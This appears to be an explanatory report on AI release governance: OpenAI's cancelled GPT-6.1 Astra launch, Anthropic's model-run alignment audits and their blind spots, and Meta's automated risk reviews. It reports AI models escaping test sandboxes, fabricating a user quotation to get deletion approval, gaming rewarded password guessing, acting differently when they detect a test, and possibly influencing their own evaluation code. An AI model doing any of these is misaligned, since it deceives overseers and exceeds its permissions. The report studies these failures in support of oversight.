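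A week earlier, OpenAI (2026) had added a note to GPT-6 Astra's system card saying it had updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. It also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated tests. If OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, it could compare the two models fairly, and harder tests would not explain why the newer model looked worse.

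Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The phrase suggests a near miss, and OpenAI could probably have found an excuse to launch if it had wanted one. The timing was also awkward because OpenAI was holding DevDay, its event for developers, the next day. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had chosen. This time OpenAI shelved the model, although it would have been easier in the short run to launch on time and correct the faults in a later model.

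### Why OpenAI became more cautious

The simplest explanation is that the models had become more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its tests had not shown any of its models, even the most advanced, to be capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A company would spend more on safety as the danger grew even if its priorities stayed the same. In the worked example from the first section, a developer that bore 10% of the harm declined to spend $3m on a check that would remove a 2% chance of a $500m accident. If the chance were 10%, the check would save the developer $5m in expected losses, so it would pay for the check.

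But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing that it was at the Critical level. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that on the day of the cancellation the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, though the institute still found its behaviour concerning. So misbehaviour in tests does not by itself explain the cancellation.

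The Hugging Face incident is the best-supported explanation for the slowdown. OpenAI named it as one of two reasons for slowing down, and the first restrictions followed immediately. The company also faced more of the consequences of weak safeguards than it usually would. It had to interrupt its own research, and Fortune (2026) reports that it deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the incident. When a chatbot flatters a lonely user into a bad decision, its developer faces no consequences that immediate.

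OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to be careful. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union, and in June 42 states demanded its records on sycophancy. The federal government was also designing a voluntary review of new models. None of this was an order to stop. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay, but an official told Axios that the notice was voluntary.

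OpenAI also had to consider its reputation with investors and staff. It was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Sceptics may suspect that the pause was for publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson accepts that alarming talk has helped AI companies in the past, but argues that many of their staff sincerely fear what they are building and that investors had begun to react badly to such talk.

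Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps to separate these explanations. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, dealt with the same federal government, and had disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access during tests. Yet days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In February it had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

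Pressures that both companies faced therefore cannot fully explain why only OpenAI paused. The differences at OpenAI were a more serious incident, the departures and its test results for Astra. However, this comparison covers only two companies over one summer, and Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were good enough.

### Whether a company should decide alone

According to Jackson, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the cancellation, but he does not say how many did. He also argues that Anthropic might exploit any delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns in order to catch up.

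OpenAI says developers should share the same limits. In a policy statement, it promises to work with other leading labs on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and to argue for compatible international ones. The standards would include rules on "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that held back progress in capabilities. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for a slower pace and stronger safety measures.

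Common limits address the same problem as the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework, but by raising rivals' standards instead of lowering OpenAI's. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a common rule lengthened development from 18 months to 69. A voluntary rule is much weaker, because a company can leave when obeying becomes expensive, which is when the rule matters most. The leading companies may also benefit if everyone moves at the same speed, since they would stay ahead. This is a reason to want someone other than the leaders to set the limits.

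Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's at all. He cites the financial incentives, the company's repeated failure to secure its models, and its apparent delay of weeks in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

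A decision not to sell something needs no outside approval, but Jackson's objection is that OpenAI might decide to release its next model when it shouldn't. Under his proposal, OpenAI could still cancel a launch by itself but would need someone else's agreement to go ahead. The harder problem is whether governments could review models well. In August, Axios reported that companies briefed on the American plans still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models. A slow or politically motivated review could keep useful products off the market, and a superficial one could lead to official approval of dangerous models. Wider access for outside assessors might reduce both risks, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to block a release.

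Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a more favourable view of the August pause. Axios reported that she argued what matters is whether labs take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Freedman said how long such efforts last would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' alignment.

### Seven weeks later

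OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work and outscored GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much. OpenAI also charged 20% less per token for it than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had continued with the rest of the GPT-6.1 series after the cancellation, selling GPT-6.1 Sol and publishing a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October.

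OpenAI therefore seems to have lost weeks of sales of one model by cancelling the launch, but not its place among the leaders. The decision looks less heroic as a result, but easier to repeat. Rapid releases leave less time for testing, but they also mean that a company loses less by abandoning a model that fails, because another will soon be ready. A company that launched one major model a year would have found the same decision much harder.

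The new model still had high-risk capabilities. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that it came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI admitted might interfere with some legitimate security research. OpenAI accepted some inconvenience to paying customers in return for a lower risk of misuse.

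A successful launch does not prove that OpenAI had corrected the faults it found in September, since a company can also release a model by lowering its standard for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does include a section on a form of deception. The most useful evidence would be the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cancelled model on the same tests of honesty and permission, and the pass mark OpenAI applied to each.

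## Anthropic's use of its own models to evaluate its models

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. Tests of this kind produce thousands of long conversations. At Anthropic, Claude models now do most of the work of running and assessing them, and experts read a small share of the results. Anthropic also uses AI feedback in training, so a fault that its models fail to recognise could survive training and then go undetected in the tests.

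### How Petri and Bloom work

In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, a free tool for testing any language model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes. The test has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to explore.
2. An auditor model turns it into a scene. It might play a manager who wants a sales report, and invent a spreadsheet with a month missing.
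3. The model under test responds, often over many turns, and can use simulated tools.
4. A judge model, which is a model grader for whole conversations, scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults.
5. Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

In a first trial of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

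*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes the scenarios and reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. Its results "correlate strongly" with the researchers' hand-labelled judgements, and they reliably separated ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave.

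A strong correlation means that the tool and people rank transcripts in a similar order, but their scores may still differ on which transcripts are unacceptable. Suppose people score five transcripts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for deception, and the tool scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, yet if transcripts are flagged at 6 or higher, people's scores would flag three and the tool's none. This difference matters a great deal when deciding whether a model is safe to release, though hardly at all when ranking models.

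### What Anthropic leaves to people

Anthropic's internal audit works like Petri on a larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards. The audit ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. An older model, Mythos 5, and a variant of it without the usual safety training conducted the sessions, and Mythos 5 scored every transcript on several dozen qualities. An audit in April used 2,300 sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method.

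Experts read hundreds of transcripts for the September assessment, which generated tens of thousands, so they presumably read a few per cent at most. How much Anthropic relies on people depends on the question, as its system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 show:

| Question | Automated evidence | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions? | Simulated sessions; models that screen training records | Experts read a sample of transcripts |
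| Can hidden instructions in an email or web page hijack it? | Attack programs; replays of known attacks | Contestants and professional testers devised attacks |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Automated virology and genetics tests | Specialists work with the model and rate its help |
| Could it replace Anthropic's researchers? | Benchmark tasks; measures of research speed | Staff give their opinions |

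Automation works best when a program can check what happened. A program checked the results of 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through a web browser with the model's extra safeguards off. Only 29 attempts succeeded, so people could review each one, and they confirmed that all 29 were in low-severity scenarios.

Biology and chemistry are much harder to check. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others tended to carry them forward. A model judge without the relevant knowledge could easily miss them too. Anthropic says one of its automated tests, on DNA designs, may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work,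 and it plans to drop the test.

Using models to simulate people also has limits. In a test of covert influence campaigns where Claude models played the targets, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because only tests with real people can show whether people come to trust a model or keep a new belief over time.

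Human graders still assessed a biology exercise for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes their finding that no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biological threshold, but asks what score would have counted as reaching it. He thinks these decisions come down to "vibes", though most of them are good. Expert grading is a limited safeguard if the company can decide afterwards what the scores mean.

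### Looking for 100 bad transcripts among 10,000

A model judge can save people a lot of reading, but it will miss some failures. In an invented example, an audit produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 show seriously bad behaviour. A judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. A more sensitive setting catches 98% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. People need ten minutes to read each flagged transcript.

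| | Normal setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Good transcripts flagged | 495 | 1,980 |
| Total for people to read | 585 | 2,078 |
| Reading time | 98 hours | 346 hours |
| Bad transcripts missed | 10 | 2 |

Reading all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, so either setting saves most of the work. But at the normal setting, only 15% of the flags are real failures, and a tired reader who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next flag too. The sensitive setting catches eight more failures but takes 248 more hours, so a team with a launch date has a reason to prefer the normal one.

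People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed. At the normal setting there are 9,415 of these, including the ten bad ones. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours to read and have a 27% chance of including any of the ten. It would be much more likely to include a failure if the judge had missed hundreds.

### Faults that the judge may share

The example assumes that the judge misses failures at random. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 bad transcripts contain a kind of fault it never detects, and that it catches 90% of the others. It would miss 46. A second judge that caught 90% of those 46 would leave about five. If the second judge also never detected that kind of fault, about 41 would remain.

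One sign of shared faults is favouritism. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the scores Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 gave a transcript changed by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when they were told Claude had written it. The bias was larger in two smaller models. Anthropic also found slight leniency in Mythos 5.1, the first in any of its models since Opus 4.7.

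These effects are small, but the test measures only the effect of telling the judge who the author is. The study of medical answers found that judges can favour their own work without being told it is theirs. A judge may also lack the knowledge to grade reliably, as Claude-4-Sonnet's poor agreement with experts suggests. Neither finding comes from the judge that Anthropic used in September.

Anthropic has sometimes added judge models from other companies. For Mythos Preview, it ran Petri on 362 scenarios, with Claude, Gemini and GPT models scoring each transcript, according to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool. It then averaged the scores. Averaging is reasonable for comparing models, but it can hide a high score from a single judge. If one judge gives a transcript 9 for deception and the other two give it 2, the average is only 4.3, even though the first judge may have been the only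 one to detect the problem.

The tested model may also realise that it is in a test. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32% (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

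This could distort even a comparison between models. Suppose both models would misbehave in 2% of situations they took to be real, and never when they suspected a test. Misbehaviour would then appear in 1.36% of Opus 5's audit transcripts and 1.14% of Mythos 5.2's. The newer model would look 16% better only because it was better at recognising tests. Anthropic says its audit scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so this matters more than an error that affects every model equally.

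Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, went further by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The auditor's score for how well its conversations pass as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring, though most of the conversations still did not pass as real.

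Anthropic's tests miss some incidents. An outside partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a compiler to read files outside its test environment. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught both this and earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that its own evaluations had missed them. It says the audit's weak points include very long tasks, groups of agents, languages other than English and impossible tasks.

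Staff reviewing training records by hand also found a problem that automated checks had missed. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks showed a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test for this behavior, and every Claude model it had released tried to guess the password in every trial. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The original checks had used older models that were not good enough to find the ways to cheat.

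After people discovered the problem, Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs, but it released Mythos 5.1 with the habit. It has since found that older models can detect many more of the tricks with more computing time and better instructions, so models may now be able to look for similar problems.

Anthropic has also begun asking Claude to review its safety reports. For the September assessment, Mythos 5 compared a draft with staff discussions on Slack. It described the draft as accurate but noted that the list of weak points omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic published the criticism with a reply. The review is a useful extra check because a model can read far more internal messages than an editor could, but the reviewer was the same model that had scored the audit.

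### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test code

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says that its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". For example, a model might change a test so that success at a dangerous task was scored as a failure, and a busy engineer might approve the change. Anthropic also warned that teams may accept code they don't fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight.

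Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is slightly circular, because the model may have helped to repair some of the tests that found no such evidence. An honest mistake is also more likely than sabotage. If Opus 4.6 had mistaken correct answers for software errors, for instance, the scores would have been too low.

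The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter article on the system card, credited Anthropic for publishing these details but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. His argument is strongest for problems like this one, which outsiders know about only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

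People had more influence on another part of the decision, which was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

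Anthropic's employees know what the job involves, which makes their opinions valuable. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and only 16 were asked. Even if they were a random sample, a unanimous answer from 16 people is compatible with about 17% of all staff disagreeing. Their answers were also more favourable to Anthropic than the automated tests, which could no longer rule out the capability. To its credit, the company still prepared a sabotage risk report that met the stricter standard, so that its compliance would not depend on this judgement.

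By September Anthropic was instead asking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and whether a model was close to replacing its researchers and engineers. It answered no to both for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that AI was speeding up this work by a factor of about 1.9.

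People still make the final decision. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams reported on the model's capabilities and a separate internal team criticised their report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. Outsiders also contribute evidence. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, though Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved it.

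### Speed, scale and cost

Anthropic gives speed as a reason for automating evaluation. When it introduced Bloom, it said that evaluations take a long time to develop and may soon become obsolete, because they leak into training data or models become too capable for them. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its auditing agents, reproduced in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, adds that human audits are hard to validate. Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

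A rough calculation suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than time. Anthropic says one audit session can contain dozens of conversations. Suppose the average is ten and a person needs 15 minutes to act out and score each conversation. The 4,100 sessions would then take 10,250 hours. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $1m, or a quarter of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. But to finish in four weeks, Anthropic would need 64 people working full time. It would need them again for every older model in the comparison and every time it changed the scenarios.

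Some failures are also too rare for people to find by reading. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found the model working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic would probably never have found this case without automated monitoring.

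So the case for using models to run and score most of the tests is strong, but it is harder to justify having experts read so few of the results. Reading another 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, about a week's work for four people, and cost roughly $17,000 at the same hourly rate. Anthropic can afford that, so a shortage of suitable experts in the weeks before a launch is a more likely explanation than cost. The Opus 4.6 system card is evidence that time was short, but Anthropic does not say there what caused the time pressure or whether anyone considered delaying the release.

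## Meta's automation of product risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses AI to look for risks in planned changes to its products, such as a new way of sharing posts or an update to the algorithm that chooses what people see. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, used internal documents to show that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

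### What the reviewers did

Reviewers considered whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Product teams could not release the change to billions of users without the reviewers' approval.

In Meta's 2024 privacy reviews, a team of experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch, according to the company's *Privacy Progress Update*. Meta's advertisement for a manager to run these reviews, *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, lists legal, public policy, security, marketing and communications staff among the participants. If people disagreed about the risks or the remedy, they had to take the dispute to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

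A review could delay a launch. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) gives the example of a grant programme for small businesses in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic. The review limited how the company could use the data it received, and the programme couldn't start until the company had confirmed that the safeguards were adequate. Facebook chose this example, so it doesn't show how often reviews delayed launches.

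Meta (2025) reported reviewing an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or about 65 every working day. It had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, and over 3,000 people at the company worked mainly on privacy.

### The FTC's order

Meta had to keep the privacy reviews. In 2012 it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, over broken privacy promises. In 2019 the government accused Meta of violating that settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules.

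The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to review every new or modified product, service or practice that involves users' information before introducing it. Meta must assess the risks, the safeguards and whether users have received enough notice, and record the decision. If the risk is material, Meta must also write a fuller report that lists any safeguards it knew about but rejected, with its reasons. Completely new products, products for minors and products that use health, financial or biometric data count as material risks.

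The order requires Zuckerberg to review material privacy risks and decisions each quarter, according to an FTC fact sheet. He must also certify that Meta is running the required privacy programme, and the FTC (2019) warned that a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years for 20 years and cannot base its findings mainly on what Meta's managers say.

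But the order does not specify whether a person or software must carry out the review before a launch. By contrast, a nearby provision on outside apps that use Meta's data calls for "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". Meta must also adjust its programme to take account of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods", a requirement it could cite in support of automating its reviews.

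### The questionnaire and the instant decision

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies risks and lists requirements to address them. The team itself has to verify that it has met those requirements before launch.

People still review some projects, including ones that involve new risks or on which the product team wants more advice. But manual review is no longer the default, according to a slide seen by Allyn and Bond, who report that product teams now decide whether to have one. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing The Information, adds that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches. They would then only advise, and product teams could choose not to consult them.

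Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and what the company calls integrity, which covers violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called parts of the report "unfortunate mischaracterizations". In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he says that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He says people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and the system applies them and sends people any issue that it flags or that the rules don't cover. But Sherman confirmed the questionnaire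 and the instant decision, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If a person writes a rule and software applies it to 1,000 projects, Meta can describe the decisions as human and its critics can describe them as automated. The choice of description matters less than whether the system can detect a project that the rule doesn't fit.

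In a hypothetical case, a team wants to show users which of their contacts are nearby. One item on the questionnaire is whether the feature collects new location data, and the team truthfully answers no, because the app already has the data. The system applies the usual rules on storage and deletion. A reviewer who had worked with victims of domestic abuse might have asked whether a violent former partner could use the feature to find someone. Meta could add that question to the questionnaire later, once someone had thought of it.

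### Objections from inside Meta

A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks and make Meta less likely to prevent "negative externalities" before they caused problems. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of how things could go wrong. Another former employee thought the change might be self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

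Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Meta says that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. Both statements could be true if speed counts for more than privacy in those evaluations. Meta gave more of the judgement about risk to teams that it assesses partly on how quickly they launch products, which is the opposite of what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends.

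Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in Facebook's public policy team, was more favourable to automation. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can only do so much in the time available. She added that people should still check the systems.

### What software can check better

Human review had its own failures. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* describes errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, the Android app did not always check whether all the members of a new group chat were approved to talk to one another. Experts discussing the plan for the app would probably have missed this error because it was in the code rather than the plan, but an automated test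 could have caught it.

Software can also enforce a rule long after the review is over. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that applies privacy controls when programs access data. A reviewer who approves a feature cannot control what another team does with the data months later. But the system's controls depend on someone correctly deciding what the data may be used for.

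The outside assessor also found problems when people still did nearly all the reviews. Its first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, concluded that Meta had laid the foundations of an effective programme but needed "substantial additional work". The published version hides the findings on privacy review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers had missed risks or merely kept poor records.

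### The 2025 cuts and the system in 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk programme managers among the groups affected.

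Michel Protti, who runs product compliance and privacy, told staff that Meta was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process with more accurate results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes him as writing that, because of this progress, "we don't need as many roles". He also said that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025).

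The savings were probably small by Meta's standards. If each of 100 employees had cost $300,000 a year, the company would save $30 million a year, about 2% of the roughly $1.5 billion it had been spending annually on privacy. Speed is a more likely motive. Allyn and Bond link the change to Meta's long effort to move faster as it competes with TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, and Sherman said that AI would "help speed up processes". Neither account shows that a particular rival's launch prompted the decision.

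By March 2026 Meta was describing the new system openly. Its stated goal in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. It does a first pass "in most cases", while experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and serious questions. Protti does not say whether experts check every result or only a sample, but a sample seems more likely because Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year.

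A newer version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 items a month, up from 1,400, although the programme now covers more than privacy. Meta has written hundreds of reusable requirements for product teams to apply. When these don't cover a new product, as happens with some AI products, senior experts decide what to do and turn their decision into another requirement. The page no longer mentions the team of privacy experts who assessed each project, or the right to take a dispute to Zuckerberg, though Meta may still have both.

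Turning decisions into rules lets one expert's work protect many products, but it also spreads the expert's mistakes. A misjudgment that would have harmed the users of one project instead affects every project that follows the rule until someone notices.

### No published error rates

Meta says the new system is more accurate, but it has not published its audit results or an error rate for either the system or the people it replaced. The employees who criticised the plan in May 2025 predicted harm but did not name a launch that an automated review had wrongly approved.

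Meta could measure this with fairly little work. Suppose the system decides 90% of 1,800 cases a month, or 1,620, and misses a serious risk in 1% of them. It would wrongly approve about 16 projects a month, or 194 a year. If experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen approvals each month without seeing the system's answer, their sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of these mistakes in any month, and would include about 12 over a year. At two hours a case, the reviews would take 200 hours a month. Meta would also need to run the same test on human decisions, since a 1% error rate might be an improvement over theirs.

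### Risks outside the order

The FTC's order protects personal information, so it covers only part of what Meta's reviewers used to consider. In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification, whereas at Meta the term refers to problems such as violent posts and falsehoods.

| Possible harm | What Meta must review under the order |
|---|---|
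| A feature shares users' data more widely | The whole change, with a written report if the risk is material |
| A children's product collects sensitive data | The data risks, with a written report |
| An app keeps teenagers up at night | Only its use of their data |
| A new algorithm spreads violent posts or falsehoods | Only its use of data |
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | Only its use of data |

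Meta could therefore end human review of the last three harms without breaking this order, as long as it still reviewed the data involved. Other laws may restrain the company. Allyn and Bond report that decisions about products and user data in the European Union will stay with the company's Irish headquarters, and EU law requires Meta to police harmful content more strictly.

*Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle a youth safety case brought by nearly all American states. Among other changes, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Software can enforce both limits, and for these harms a fixed limit may protect teenagers better than a reviewer whom a product team can argue with. But it will not help with a danger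 that nobody had thought of when the parties settled.

The American privacy group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot make up for flawed policies. It says Meta changed the limits on its chatbots only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. An automated reviewer that followed the old limits would presumably have approved such conversations. But people had set those limits, so keeping human reviewers would have helped only if they had been willing and able to challenge the limits.

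### How far the mandate protects human judgement

The order requires Meta to assess risks and put safeguards in place, and it requires the assessor to test whether those safeguards work. An automated review that approved everything would violate the order even if its records were complete. But if software assesses the risks well, the provision on launches does not clearly require a person to review individual projects. The human judgement that the order requires comes mainly from Zuckerberg, a board committee and the assessor, who see the results after many of the products have launched.

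They also have a lot to read. At 1,800 items a month, Meta makes 5,400 decisions a quarter. It must give the assessor the list of privacy decisions at least 21 days before the board committee meets. If all 5,400 involved privacy, one person working eight hours each weekday for those three weeks would have 80 seconds for each. A team could read more carefully, and a well-chosen sample might expose a pattern of errors, but neither could replace an expert who knew the project and could stop it before launch.

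In 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger check, which would have barred Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. The proposal would also have tightened the rules on privacy review. Meta has been fighting the FTC's attempt to reopen the order, and an appeals court revived its challenge, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer argued in autumn 2026 that only a federal court in Washington has jurisdiction over the settlement. If Meta wins, the FTC would probably need that court's agreement before requiring a person to approve even the riskiest launches.

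## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

Meta's outside assessor sees many decisions only after the products have launched. OpenAI's nonprofit board has the legal power to intervene much earlier, and one of its committees can stop a release.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. The founders later decided they needed a for-profit arm to attract talented staff and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control the for-profit arm, but his co-founders refused. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Sam Altman recalls that when they asked Musk what would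 happen to his control if he died, he suggested passing it to his children.

### A board with no duty to investors

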